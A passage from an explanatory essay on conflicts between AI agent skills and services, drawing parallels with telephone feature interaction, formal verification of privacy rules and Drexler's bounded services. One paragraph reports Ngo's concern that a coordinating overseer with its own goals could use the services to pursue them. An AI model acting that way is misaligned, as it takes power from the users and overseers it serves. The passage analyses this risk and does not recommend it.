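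4. Write requirements in English, for example that emails about an event must leave out private information unless the user authorises it.
5. Turn each requirement into a rule that a program can enforce. Here the rule makes an event's details private to those attending, and anything derived from private information at least as private. No email may contain data that are private from its recipient.

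An AI could go through these steps for far more combinations than a person. But step 3 involves a choice about whose losses matter, and step 5 can change what a requirement means. In the example, the agent moves Bob's meeting to 3 o'clock because of the user's medical appointment. On a strict reading of the rule, the new time derives from private information, so the agent may not tell it to Bob. Another rule requires the agent to notify everyone attending. A proof tool could report that the two rules conflict, but not which one the user would rather relax. Doshi and colleagues leave such questions to the user, who can confirm what is private.

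A proof can also be correct about a model that doesn't match the real system. Du Bousquet's description of telephone users, for example, left out things that real users could do. Calder and colleagues stress that results about a formal model are valuable only if engineers can relate them to the working system.

Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can determine, for every agent that can run arbitrary programs, whether it will run a dangerous one. If the agent's memory and running time are limited, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it may take impractically long. Developers can make the task easier by restricting what an agent can do. Doshi and colleagues favour agents with narrow tasks because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that does everything. This supports Drexler's preference for bounded services, at least when each service is considered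 on its own.

AI might help most before anyone attempts a proof, by finding what the feature descriptions leave unclear. Many researchers reported that writing formal descriptions of telephone features forced them to make ambiguous points explicit. An AI that read du Bousquet's twelve descriptions might have asked when each feature expects a call to end, which her properties did not cover. People would still have had to answer, just as the contest's organisers had to decide what Teen Line required. If the AI guessed the answer instead, the proof could succeed while the misunderstanding remained.

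### A coordinating model could settle conflicts as they arise

A system could also leave conflicts to a capable model that oversees the services while they run. Drexler's proposal includes coordination among the services. He suggests matching tasks to services by comparing numerical representations of both, which could reflect the subject, the kind of output and any time limits. This would help find a suitable service but would not show whether two suitable services work together. Nearly all the harmful skills that Dong and colleagues studied suited the topic.

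A coordinator would have to notice each conflict, find out what the people involved want, and act before any harm occurs. Telephone managers had little information about what people wanted, but a language model can read a user's instructions and calendar, or ask her. Noticing the conflict may be harder, because nothing looks like a conflict when an agent lists some events, moves a meeting and sends an email.

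The experiments with skills give mixed evidence. The models that Razmara and colleagues tested did badly with two separate skills but well after a stronger model had merged them. A capable model can evidently reconcile two sets of instructions when that is its task, but the experiment did not test whether the model would notice a conflict while doing another task.

An overseer that coordinates the services may bring its own risks. Ngo argued that combining services for new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world, and that an overseer would probably have to carry out and monitor complex plans over long periods. If it had its own goals, it could use the services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer from bounded services too. Developers would then face the same problem of combining separate parts inside the overseer.

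Even a reliable coordinator acts for a particular user. If A wants to hide her number and B wants to know who is calling, their wishes conflict however well their coordinators reason. The coordinators can compromise only if each can find out what the other's user would accept, but companies that sell competing AI services have the same reasons for secrecy as telephone companies had. A's coordinator may not even be able to find out which services B uses.
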